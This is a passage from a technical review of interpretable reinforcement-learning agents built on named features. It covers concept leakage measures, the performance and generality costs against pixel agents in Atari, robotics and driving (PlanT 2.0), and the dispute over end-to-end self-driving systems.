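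These entropies have to be estimated for real models. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict y from both the true concepts and the model's values, then compare their errors. They tested this on artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. But the estimates also depended on the kind of classifier, and a few were negative, although the true quantity can't be. A small positive estimate is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

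*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two published scores, each for a different kind of leakage. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and 0.012 on these measures, and a probabilistic version had the highest scores, 0.108 and 0.041. Each figure comes from a single training run.

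Another model in that comparison, ECBM, scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept values therefore don't explain the answer, even though they don't leak. A low leakage score is useful only if the decision depends on the concepts.

All of these measures need the true concept values. All except interconcept leakage also need a correct answer, which the bird and X-ray data include but a game doesn't provide. A designer could instead use the action a strong policy would choose, but the result would then depend on that policy.

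Other measures look for the missing concepts that encourage leakage. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is the information that the true concepts c carry about the answer, as a share of what the concepts and the raw input x carry together. If C is 1, the concepts contain everything relevant in the input, and a leaky value has nothing to add.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions between named concepts and unnamed features found inside a network. They give the example of a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. But going deeper into a round Earth shortens both, so depth is related to both concepts in the same direction even though they oppose each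 other on the surface. This contradiction suggests that a concept is missing from the navigator's list.

Parisini and colleagues ran 50 simulations of each kind of Earth and found significantly more such contradictions on the round one. They could detect the difference only after giving more weight to the features that affected the network's predictions. A check of this kind could be valuable for agents because DRS, the selection method described earlier, can't find a concept that is missing from its bank. However, the experiments did not include any agents.

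### A channel beside the concepts

If the concepts are incomplete, a designer can also openly give the policy additional information, as a set of unnamed numbers alongside the predicted concepts. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) calls these additional numbers a residual.

The agents play a game of tag in which a team of defenders tries to keep attackers from reaching a goal. The concepts include whether an opponent is within range, which opponent to pursue, the attackers' strategy, and each opponent's position and orientation. Some agents received all of these concepts and no residual. Others received only range, target and strategy, and a residual. With two players on each side, the agents with a residual had nine concept values and 23 unnamed values in the residual.

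The table shows how often the defenders won. In the "corrected" columns, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one at each step.

| Game | All concepts | All concepts, corrected | Some concepts and residual | Some concepts and residual, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
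| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

The residual carried a lot of useful information. Agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with the same three kinds of concept but no residual won only 23% of the simulated games with two players a side, compared with 51% for agents with a residual. A person who read only the concepts would have missed much of the information the policy used.

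On real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones, correcting the concepts raised the win rate from 25% to 95% for agents without a residual, but did not help those with one. The residual could be the cause, since nobody can correct a number without knowing what it stands for. But the agents with a residual also lacked the concepts for position and orientation, and this could account for the whole difference. When only range, target and strategy were corrected, even the agents with all the concepts won just 20% of their games on real robots. Each of these real-robot figures comes from only 20 games.

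To try to keep the residual from duplicating the concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues removed some of the correlation between the two. Removing more made training less stable. Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown that removing correlations is not enough. In their experiments with handwritten digits, they could still predict each concept from parts of the model that represented other concepts after the correlations were removed. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

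Havasi and colleagues designed a side-channel of additional, unnamed yes-or-no concepts that can be switched off. To switch it off, a small network estimates these concepts from the named ones alone, which removes whatever the image would have added. Comparing the results with the channel on and off shows how much the model depends on unnamed information. Correcting the named concepts still worked in their experiments, though less well for birds when the model had very few named concepts. With a side-channel, the designer at least knows that the explanation is incomplete, whereas with leakage, the same information is hidden in values that appear to have a clear meaning.

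### Overriding a concept to see what changes

A more direct check is to change a concept's value and see what the agent does. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tests for leakage in teams of agents this way, replacing each agent's concept estimates with the true values from the environment. If the policy depends on information hidden in the estimates, the agents should play worse with the true values, as in the Pong example.

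By this standard, the tag agents without a residual did well. They had learned their concepts and policy jointly, which encourages leakage, but replacing their concept estimates with the true values raised their win rate in every version of the game. This suggests that the policies didn't depend heavily on leaked information. It doesn't rule out leakage, because the benefit of correcting errors may have outweighed the loss of that information.

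Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, counted how often overriding a feature changed the agent's action. His agents play Go on a 7-by-7 board. A clustering algorithm sorts the internal activity of a trained network into 64 groups, and a new policy learns to choose a move from the group number alone. In each of 500 positions, he replaced the group number with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 trials.

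Pravetz correctly concludes that the concepts cause the agent's decisions, but this follows almost entirely from the design. The policy receives only the group number, so overriding that number is the only way to change its move, and the test could fail only if many groups led to the same move. The test is more informative for agents with a residual, or for a model like ECBM, where the decision may bypass the concepts.

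Pravetz also measured how much each concept matters by disabling it, which meant playing random legal moves whenever the concept was active. Disabling the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Disabling another concept, active in 15.4% of positions, lowered it from 100% to 51.8%. A person could therefore not tell from frequency alone which concept the agent relied on most.

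However, these concepts have no names. "Concept 16" is essential for winning, but a person would have to study the positions in that group to describe what they have in common. That description might not apply to another agent, because the clustering algorithm produced noticeably different groups when it started from different random values.

Counting changed actions also can't distinguish a faithful concept from a leaky one. In the Pong example, raising "ball above paddle" from 0.7 to 1.0 makes the paddle move 50 pixels instead of 20, which would count as a success. The tester has to predict the new action from the concept's name before making the change. Zabounidis and colleagues came closer to this. When they set the concept "opponent within range" to "yes", the agents tried to tag far more often. When they changed the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that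 side. A person would expect both changes from the names.

A complementary test keeps the concept's true value fixed and changes something its name doesn't mention. For instance, a designer could move the ball from 10 to 40 pixels above the paddle. A value that encodes only "ball above paddle" should stay about the same, but the leaky one would rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Can people predict what the agent will do?

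Features can pass all these tests and still not help people understand the agent. A quarter of the Pong concept bank contains 57 accurate concepts, and a person may not be able to tell which of them determined the last move. To check whether the features help, researchers have to give people a task that requires understanding the agent, such as predicting its next action, deciding when to correct it or finding a fault.

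Such a study has to compare two explanations of the same policy. For example, one group could see the Pong screen with an importance map, and another could see the named features and the path through a decision tree. If each group watched a different agent, the result might depend on which agent was easier to predict. The network in one of Pravetz's Go agents grouped all positions together, so its policy always preferred the same move, but it still won 98% of its games because the opposing program was easy to exploit. People could predict this agent after a few games without understanding its concepts.

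The results also need a suitable baseline. If a Pong agent keeps its paddle still in 60% of the test positions, someone who always answers "stay" is right 60% of the time. A group that scores 65% with an explanation has therefore learned very little from it.

The choice of test positions matters even more. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that someone who wrongly believes the agent relies on the ball's position will predict the agent's moves almost as well as someone who knows it relies on the opponent's. Testing only ordinary positions would therefore miss this misunderstanding, but adding positions with the lazy opponent, which stops moving after it hits the ball, would reveal it.

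The experiments with concept policies included no such test with people. In the tag games, a program made every correction, and Zabounidis and colleagues left a full analysis of interpretability to later work. They conjecture that a larger residual makes an agent harder to understand. Pravetz had no human participants, and the people in the HackAtari study played the games but did not judge explanations.

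Some evidence comes from individual experts. Delfosse and colleagues noticed the Pong shortcut in a tree, and an agricultural specialist approved the features in a program for fertilising maize. The first case shows that named features can help people find a real fault. But these readers knew the method or the subject well, so neither case shows whether other people would benefit. No comparable group looked for the same fault with pixel-based explanations, so it is also unclear how much the named features helped.

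### Measures that stand in for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use simple counts instead, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree, the number of final actions in it or the number of input features. These counts help compare two trees that use the same features, since the smaller one is almost certainly easier to follow.

Leakage can make a count of features misleading. With the leaky value of "ball above paddle", the Pong policy fits into one formula with one input. A policy that received a strictly yes-or-no value and a separate feature for distance would need two inputs and look more complicated, even though a person could understand it correctly and safely fix either value. A designer who picked the policy with the fewest features would therefore get the misleading one.

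Measures of leakage have the opposite weakness, since they don't account for size. A policy with hundreds of features and no leakage would get a perfect score, but nobody could keep track of all those features. A designer therefore needs to measure both size and leakage. Even together, these measures don't show how many features a particular reader can handle. Finding that number would require a study in which people tried to predict or correct policies of different sizes.

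## What do named features cost in performance?

Comparisons between agents that use named features and agents that use pixels often mix the final score, the experience needed to reach it, the computing time, and the work of building the feature extractor. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, an agent that reads coordinates from a simulator may learn within an hour, but that hour doesn't include the work of finding the coordinates in the simulator's memory.

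### SCoBots against pixel agents

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with pixel agents on nine Atari games. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO, and trained for 20 million frames. The researchers report that SCoBots did at least as well as the pixel agents in every game and better in five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis).

The table shows average scores over three training runs. For the agents in the fourth column, people removed the features they considered unimportant. These agents also received extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing.

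| Game | Pixels | SCoBots, all features | SCoBots, features chosen by people | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
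| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The claim about all nine games holds only if the reader takes the better SCoBots column for Boxing, where the agents with hand-picked features scored 21 points less than the pixel agents. The third column is the fairer test of the input, because its agents had no extra rewards and their features weren't chosen game by game. Their lead over the pixel agents was clear in Asterix and probably real in Boxing and Kangaroo, but in Seaquest and Tennis it was smaller than the variation between their own training runs. In Skiing, both kinds of agent averaged the same score, which was worse than random play, so they had probably settled on the same useless behaviour.

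Named features therefore lowered these agents' scores little, if at all, but the pixel agents in the comparison were weak. Delfosse and colleagues also limited the size of each reward and trained pixel agents on an older version of the games, in which the console never repeats an action at random. With the same 20 million frames of training, these agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, far above any SCoBots score in the table. The researchers report no SCoBots scores for the older version, so SCoBots might have scored higher there too. The pixel PPO agents in the HackAtari tests, trained on 200 million frames, were also far ahead in Kangaroo.

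The pixel agents also had more to learn. SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions that OCAtari had decoded from the game's memory, while the pixel agents had to learn to recognise the objects from reward alone, within the same 20 million frames. The experiment shows what an agent can do with accurate named features, but not what it takes to get them from a screen.

### Training time

SCoBots with hand-picked features trained for about 7.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 hours for the pixel agents. With all the features, SCoBots took almost 12.5 hours.

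The number of objects explains most of the difference, because the number of relational features grows with the number of pairs of objects. In Pong, which has few objects, SCoBots with all their features needed 7 hours 41 minutes, and the pixel agents needed 10 hours 55 minutes. In Seaquest, SCoBots needed more than 25 hours with all their features and just under nine with only the chosen features, while the pixel agents needed almost 11. Delfosse and colleagues note that their program computes the features one after another on an ordinary processor, so a better program could save much of this time.

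An extractor that works from images would add time instead. OCAtari's vision method is far slower than its memory reader, and the hours above include only the memory reader. They also exclude the time people spent decoding each game's memory and deciding which features to remove.

### Missed and misplaced objects

Delfosse and colleagues added errors to the object list to imitate a real object detector. Each object had a 5% chance of going undetected, and its horizontal and vertical positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. When agents trained on this noisy input, their scores stayed about the same in every game except Kangaroo, where scores clearly fell.

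These errors grow when an agent subtracts one noisy position from another. The difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. In the Pong example from the start of this report, the ball moves only 2 pixels down per step, so a single estimate of its vertical speed would be almost useless. The agents could still play, probably because they got a new reading at every step and the paddle is 16 pixels tall.

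The agents in this test were neural networks, however, which can respond to a slightly wrong distance with a slightly different preference. A decision tree may be more sensitive, because a small error can change which branch it takes. The Skiing tree described earlier turns right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away. If the true distance is 12 pixels, noise of this size would push the reading above 15 about a quarter of the time, and the tree would take the wrong branch.

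Real detectors may also lose the same small object repeatedly, as the one that Grandien and colleagues used in Pong often did with the ball. If a detector misses the ball 5% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of losing it for four steps in a row is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. The noise test is therefore good evidence that agents tolerate small random errors, but weak evidence about detectors that fail systematically.

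### Robots with measurements or a camera

Simulated robots allow a cleaner comparison because the simulator can supply either kind of input for the same task. The DeepMind Control Suite is a standard set of such tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run or a dog stand up. The agent can receive either measurements such as joint angles and speeds, which researchers call "state" input, or an image of the robot. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) explains that the physics and rewards are the same in both cases. Images are generally harder to learn from because they show only part of the state. For example, one leg may hide another.

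Agents that learn from images have long lagged behind agents given state input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, write that image-based agents need much more experience and generalise worse. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) leaves out one of the hardest tasks, teaching a humanoid to run using image input, because the standard set-up needs 30 million frames, ten times as many as the medium-difficulty tasks.

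Data augmentation narrowed the gap. DrQ-v2, a 2021 method that became the usual starting point for later work, shifts each stored image at random by a few pixels before the network learns from it. The shift doesn't change the robot's situation, so the network learns to give similar answers for slightly different images instead of memorising exact pixel values. Random shifts also help outside the Control Suite. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent learns to align crystals, they significantly improved both algorithms tested.

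World models, such as those in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, were another improvement. A world model is a network that learns to predict the result of each action, usually in a compressed form, so that the agent can plan or practise on predictions. Learning from images is still difficult with a world model, because the model has to learn to interpret images and to predict at the same time. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives this explanation for why its change to DreamerV3 helped less with images than with state input.

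Some of the remaining gap came from the pixel agents' networks, which had barely changed in years, and had little to do with images. Kim and colleagues kept a standard learning algorithm with data augmentation but redesigned the network, using ideas that had already worked for agents with state input. The new network keeps its internal values and weights from growing too large, which makes learning more stable. On 11 medium-difficulty tasks, this change alone moved the agent from well behind the world models to slightly ahead of TD-MPC2.

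The redesigned agent still didn't fully succeed on the seven hardest tasks, and Kim and colleagues say that visual agents still perform worse than state-based agents. They compared their agent with other pixel agents, so their scores don't measure the difference.

*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared training on state input with training on images, using a different set of simulated robots. The algorithm and settings were the same for both, except that the agents trained on images had extra layers to process them. The final rewards were similar, but the agents trained on images needed two to four times as many rounds of training.

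This may understate the disadvantage of images, because the agents with images had help from the state during training. Their critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is needed only during training, received the simulator's exact measurements. The method also tests small variations of each sequence of actions in copies of the simulator that don't draw images, which saves a lot of memory. You et al. estimate that PPO would need about 50 gigabytes for 4,096 simulated robots with cameras, while their method draws images for only 64 robots and uses about 10 gigabytes.

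Limited computing power affects what researchers study. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* does most of its analysis on state input for this reason. In *SkillBlender* (2025), a humanoid robot had to push a box using images from its own camera, and none of the three methods tested completed the task. The researchers blame the general difficulty of learning from images and the small number of simulations they could run in parallel (at most 64).

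State input can be harder to learn from than camera images because it may leave out useful information. You et al. trained a humanoid robot to run over hurdles. The usual named features for terrain are a height map, which lists ground heights at points near the robot. The map covers only a short distance, while a camera can show hurdles further ahead. The agent with the height map could be harder to train than the one with the camera. A designer could extend the map, but would first have to notice that it was too short.

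### Object-centric world models

World models that learn from pixels tend to handle small objects poorly. They are usually trained to redraw the screen, and the error is summed over all pixels, so a large background counts for much more than a small enemy. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Hollow Knight, a visually complex action game. A pixel-based world model called STORM redrew the scenery accurately but left out the boss the player was supposed to fight.

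Their remedy, OC-STORM, gives the world model extra information about the important objects. A person first outlines these objects in six frames of an Atari game, or in 12 frames for each Hollow Knight boss. Cutie, a segmentation model trained on ordinary videos, then tracks the objects through the game and represents each one as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The world model receives these vectors along with a small image of the screen and learns to predict how both will change, and the policy trains on these predictions.

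Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps of experience per game. The scores in the table are human-normalized, so random play scores 0% and a reference human scores 100%. In half of the games, the segmentation model could reliably find every object that matters for playing.

| Agent | Mean, all games | Median, all games | Mean, 13 games with reliable detection | Mean, other 13 games |
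|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 114.2% | 42.5% | 147.7% | 80.8% |
| STORM with objects (OC-STORM) | 134.8% | 43.8% | 186.2% | 83.4% |
| DreamerV3, small version | 106.6% | 33.2% | 144.0% | 69.2% |
| DreamerV3, small version, with objects | 119.4% | 42.6% | 160.8% | 78.0% |

Adding objects raised the mean for both world models, and OC-STORM beat STORM in 18 of the 26 games. But the mean depends heavily on a few games in which people score only slightly better than random play. In Krull, the human reference score is 2,666 and the random-play score is 1,598, so OC-STORM's improvement from 6,522 to 9,715 counts as 299 percentage points. Krull alone accounts for more than half of the rise in the mean from 114.2% to 134.8%, while the median barely changed.

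Some agents that learn only from pixels did better still. DIAMOND, whose world model generates images the way modern picture generators do, had a mean of 145.9% but a lower median, 37.3%. Δ-IRIS beat OC-STORM on both measures, with a mean of 138.3% and a median of 59.4%. On the same kind of graphics processor, however, training took an average of 2.9 days for DIAMOND and 1.0 for Δ-IRIS, but only 0.2 for OC-STORM. An object-based agent can therefore be the better choice when computing time is scarce, even if it doesn't score highest.

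Hollow Knight is a more demanding test because its scenes are crowded and full of movement. After 100,000 steps, or about three hours of play, OC-STORM won 48% of its fights against the boss Mage Lord, compared with 5% for STORM, and 100% against Hornet Protector, compared with 67%. It won less often than STORM against God Tamer (55% versus 70%), although it did more damage on average. Neither agent beat the hardest boss, Pure Vessel, in that time. There were only three training runs per boss, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

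Labelling took little human time. At five seconds a frame, a person would need about seven hours to label the 5,000 frames that LICORICE used in Pong. OC-STORM needs only six labelled frames per game, although outlining an object takes longer than typing in its position. OC-STORM also takes longer to train than STORM. With three objects, training on one graphics processor took 6.3 hours instead of 3.7.

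Zhang and colleagues also tested how wrong or missing object information affects agents that receive no image. When they erased object vectors at random in Boxing and Pong, agents still learned, but scored lower the more often vectors were erased. Leaving out the object that the player controls hurt performance badly. Including the brick wall among the objects in Breakout may have made the agent worse, because Cutie treats the wall as a single object and captures little about which bricks are gone. Cutie also has trouble with identical objects, and sometimes lost track of one of the Mantis Lords, a group of bosses that look alike.

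OC-STORM supports the idea that organising the input by objects helps an agent learn from little experience. It doesn't show that names help, because none of the 2,048 numbers has a name. The agent still needs the small image because the vectors can't describe walls, tunnels or open space. A readable version would need named properties in place of the vectors and another way to describe the background, and it might lose part of the gain.

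### Champion-level agents

Most of the Atari agents above trained briefly, so their scores are weak evidence of how good an agent with structured input can eventually become. Larger projects provide better evidence. In 2019, OpenAI Five defeated the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a fantasy battle game for teams of five. That year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands many units. Both agents learned from structured game data instead of the screen a human player sees. OpenAI Five received thousands of values from the game's programming interface, such as the positions and health of the characters. AlphaStar received a list of units with their properties, along with simplified maps.

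The Gran Turismo series of racing simulators allows a comparison between the two kinds of input. In 2021, Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players. It relied on precise measurements supplied by the game, including the course of the track ahead and the positions of other cars. On a real track, much of this information would have to come from instruments outside the car.

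Agents with cameras caught up in stages:

- Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced part of the measurements with information extracted from game images and reached the level of expert human drivers.
- Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, beat the best human times with an agent that used only a driver's-eye view and quantities a car can measure on board, such as its speed. There was only one car on the track.
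- Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, added opponents. Their agent has a memory, so that it can keep track of cars and bends it no longer sees. They report champion-level performance and say that it consistently beat the game's built-in drivers.

Structured input didn't prevent Sophy, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar from reaching the highest human level. The racing results also show that it wasn't necessary, at least for the agent that finally drives the car. In training, both of the later racing agents still relied on exact measurements of the whole track. In Lee and colleagues' version, as in the robot experiments by You and colleagues, only the critic received such measurements. This captures much of the benefit of named features for learning, but it doesn't help people understand the finished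 policy, because that policy still works from images.

The champion-level agents with structured input used large neural networks to choose their actions, and nobody could follow the calculation behind even a single move. In Dota 2, even the input was too long for a person to take in. These agents are therefore evidence about how structured input affects performance, but not about how requiring a policy that people can read would affect it.

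### Separating the losses

A designer can separate the sources of performance loss by changing one part of the agent at a time. In the Boxing experiments by Grandien and colleagues, agents given the true objects scored no lower than agents given pixels. Errors in extracting the objects lowered the score about twice as much as the later conversion into rules.

Using named features reduces performance little if they contain everything the task requires. Agents with accurate features often learn from less experience, and the robot experiments suggest they need only a quarter to half as much. If the features omit something the task requires, the loss can be large and more training won't remove it, as the theory of state abstraction predicts. In the OCCAM experiments, the named-feature agents scored about half as much as the pixel agents in River Raid, where the object list omits the river banks.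 The hurdle task had the same problem, and treating a brick wall as one object also leaves out necessary information.

Small random extraction errors did almost no harm in eight of nine games. A detector that repeatedly misses an important object does much more damage, especially if the policy never trained on the detector's mistakes, as in the Pong experiments with MOC.

Forcing the policy into a readable form can also lower the score, or the policy can end up too large to read. In the HackAtari tests, the SCoBots trees scored less than 60% as much as the networks with named features in Boxing and Breakout, but about the same in Freeway. This comparison is rough, because the agents probably differed in more than the form of the policy. For the simulated running robot, VIPER's tree nearly matched the network but was far too large to read.

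Better features can reduce this last loss in performance. Trees depend on relational features much more than networks do, so a designer who wants a tree has to put more work into the features.

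## What do named features cost in generality?

When an agent moves from Pong to Boxing, pixel input keeps the same form, while named features have to change because "distance between ball and paddle" has no meaning in Boxing. Some features carry over, such as the kinds of distance and speed that SCoBots compute in all nine of their games. But for each game, someone still has to decide what counts as an object and build an extractor to find it.

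A list of features can also go out of date when the task gets harder. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a policy that drives a car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The policy learned by imitating a rule-based expert driver, not from reward, but its input raises the same questions. The policy receives a list of nearby objects, each with a class, position, heading, size and speed.

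The original PlanT, from 2022, was designed for an older set of test routes where pedestrians didn't matter and cars could ignore stop signs, so its input included neither. For newer routes, the researchers added five classes by hand: pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights. They also added a simple map of the road and extended the range ahead from 30 metres to up to 100 metres. A camera already shows most of these things, so a camera-based policy would have needed retraining but not a new kind of input.

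Some of the new entries make sense only in the simulator. The list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, because otherwise the car can get stuck waiting for a pedestrian who won't set off until it comes closer. On a real street, this rule would leave out a child standing at the kerb. The list also includes static objects only from construction sites, since no others matter on the test routes.

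### Mazes, fences and cloth

Lists of objects are poor at representing things that aren't objects. Delfosse and colleagues cite the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as a limitation of SCoBots. Suppose a ghost is 20 pixels to the player's right. In an open corridor, the player has to flee. If there is a wall between them, the ghost may have to travel 150 pixels to reach the player, who can keep eating. The distance feature is 20 in both cases, so no rule based on it alone can be right in both.

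Listing each piece of wall as an object wouldn't help much, because what matters is how the pieces join up. The researchers suggest representations that would let an agent search for the shortest route with a path-finding method such as A*. A designer could then add the feature "distance the nearest ghost must travel", a single readable number. However, the extractor would need an accurate map of every maze, and readers of the decision tree would have to trust a search that doesn't appear in it.

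Terrain, cloth and liquids are harder to summarise. A designer can describe terrain by its height at 400 points, or a towel by the positions of 400 points on its surface. Each number has a clear name, but a person can't tell from the list that the towel is folded in half. A crowd can be described by a list of people, which may be too long to read, or by a single density figure, which leaves out that one person is running towards the road.

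The driving policy, PlanT 2.0, repeatedly hits fences in one CARLA scenario because its input doesn't include them. In this scenario, oncoming vehicles stray into the car's lane and it has to move over, but on some rural roads a fence along the right-hand edge limits how far it can go. The expert driver takes the fence into account. Imitating more of the expert's drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the policy can't tell a road with a fence from one without.

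The road map can't show the fence accurately because each of its pixels covers half a metre. The researchers could add fences to the object list as many short sections, but PlanT 2.0 compares every item with every other, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the policy needs another way to represent occupied space.

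### Any number of objects, but only known kinds

Named features don't have to form a list of fixed length. A street may contain three cars or thirty, and a set-based policy can handle both. In its simplest form, it computes

action = ρ(Σ φ(x_i)),

where x_i holds the features of object i, and φ and ρ are learned functions. The policy applies the same φ to every object and adds up the results, so the sum has the same size for any number of objects and doesn't depend on their order. A graph-based policy also applies a learned function to pairs of objects, for example to represent that one car is about to pull out in front of another. PlanT 2.0 uses attention, which replaces the plain sum with a weighted one and computes the weights from the objects themselves.

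In practice, the order of the list can still matter. PlanT 2.0 also encodes each item's place in the list, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured the effect of reordering the list without changing the objects. In about one case in a hundred, the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second (about 7 kilometres per hour). The planned path changed by more than 1.5 metres equally often.

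None of these designs helps with a kind of object that nobody listed. If a horse walks onto the road, a detector trained on the listed classes may miss it or label it as something else. Even if the detector identified the horse correctly, PlanT 2.0 could not represent it as one, because it has a separate learned input layer for each class and none for horses. Logic rules have the same limit, since a rule about "any key" covers a fifth key but not a door code.

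A designer can add a class for "other obstacles", but the policy then can't tell a horse from a wardrobe, even though the horse might suddenly move. The policy also has to learn how to treat the class from whatever examples it contains. PlanT 2.0's static objects came only from construction sites, and the policy learned to react to the traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the warning sign in the lane, the policy planned to drive straight into it. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the policy swerved as if the site were still in the way. The policy had the exact position of every object but had not learned to use those positions to work out whether its path was blocked.

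### Finding faults by editing the list

The researchers could run these tests easily because they only had to change entries in a list. With a camera-based policy, they would have had to produce convincing new images and then work out whether a mistake came from vision or from planning.

In another test, the car was waiting behind an obstacle because of oncoming traffic, and the researchers changed only the direction it was facing. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenarios, although the traffic was still there. The expert pulls out only when the road is free, so in the training data a car at an angle nearly always has a clear road. The policy had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it was safe to go.

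Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that camera-based policies in CARLA probably have similar faults, since most of the causes lie in the expert and the training data. They didn't test this.

A list of objects doesn't show which ones affected a decision, so a common shortcut is to assume that objects with large attention weights matter most. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested this assumption in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed or path changed by more than the thresholds above. They then tried to identify the same objects by combining PlanT 2.0's attention weights in three ways.

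None of the three found all the relevant objects. A looser cut-off found more of them but also flagged many that made no difference. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction and less well on wider roads and at junctions, where a person would need an explanation more.

Removing one object at a time can also mislead. If two stopped cars block the lane one behind the other, removing either may leave the plan unchanged, so both would count as irrelevant. A tester would have to remove them together to see their effect.

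PlanT 2.0 also scored well on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes. It completed 83.8% of them successfully, compared with 69.1% for the best sensor-based policy in the comparison. On 20 much longer routes, it scored 28.6 out of 100, while the best sensor-based policy scored 4.9 and the expert scored 61.6. But PlanT 2.0 received exact object positions from the simulator, while the sensor-based policies had to find the objects in sensor data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a real car would drive from a list of objects.

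### The dispute over self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies disagree about how much of this structure to keep. Axios reports in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its system end to end but has it produce explicit objects and road elements along the way.

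The case for going straight from images to driving rests largely on rare events. Nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up on a road, or everything about it that might matter. A plastic bag and a rock of the same size could both be recorded as "static object, 40 centimetres wide", but a driver should brake hard only for the rock. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, also argues that human values are very hard to write down as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network can learn subtle value judgments from examples of real driving.

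Waymo accepts much of this argument. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no list of variables is enough to make a good driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so passing could look safe from a list of objects and lanes alone. Waymo therefore added a vision-language model, based on Google's Gemini, which can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

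The argument for keeping objects is that they help engineers find and prevent faults. Elluswamy himself said Tesla had used a modular system because it was "so much easier to debug". If Waymo's engineers know what was in a scene, they can check whether the perception module found it, without involving the rest of the system. Waymo also uses the objects and road elements for safety checks while the car is driving, and a separate layer verifies each path the network proposes.

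A program can do such a check, rejecting a path that crosses a pedestrian's, even if nobody understands why the network produced that path. Named features then make the decision easier to check but not to explain, and the check can still fail if the pedestrian is missing from the list.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo had built one for research, called EMMA, which turned camera images into planned paths. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's researchers reported that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing power.

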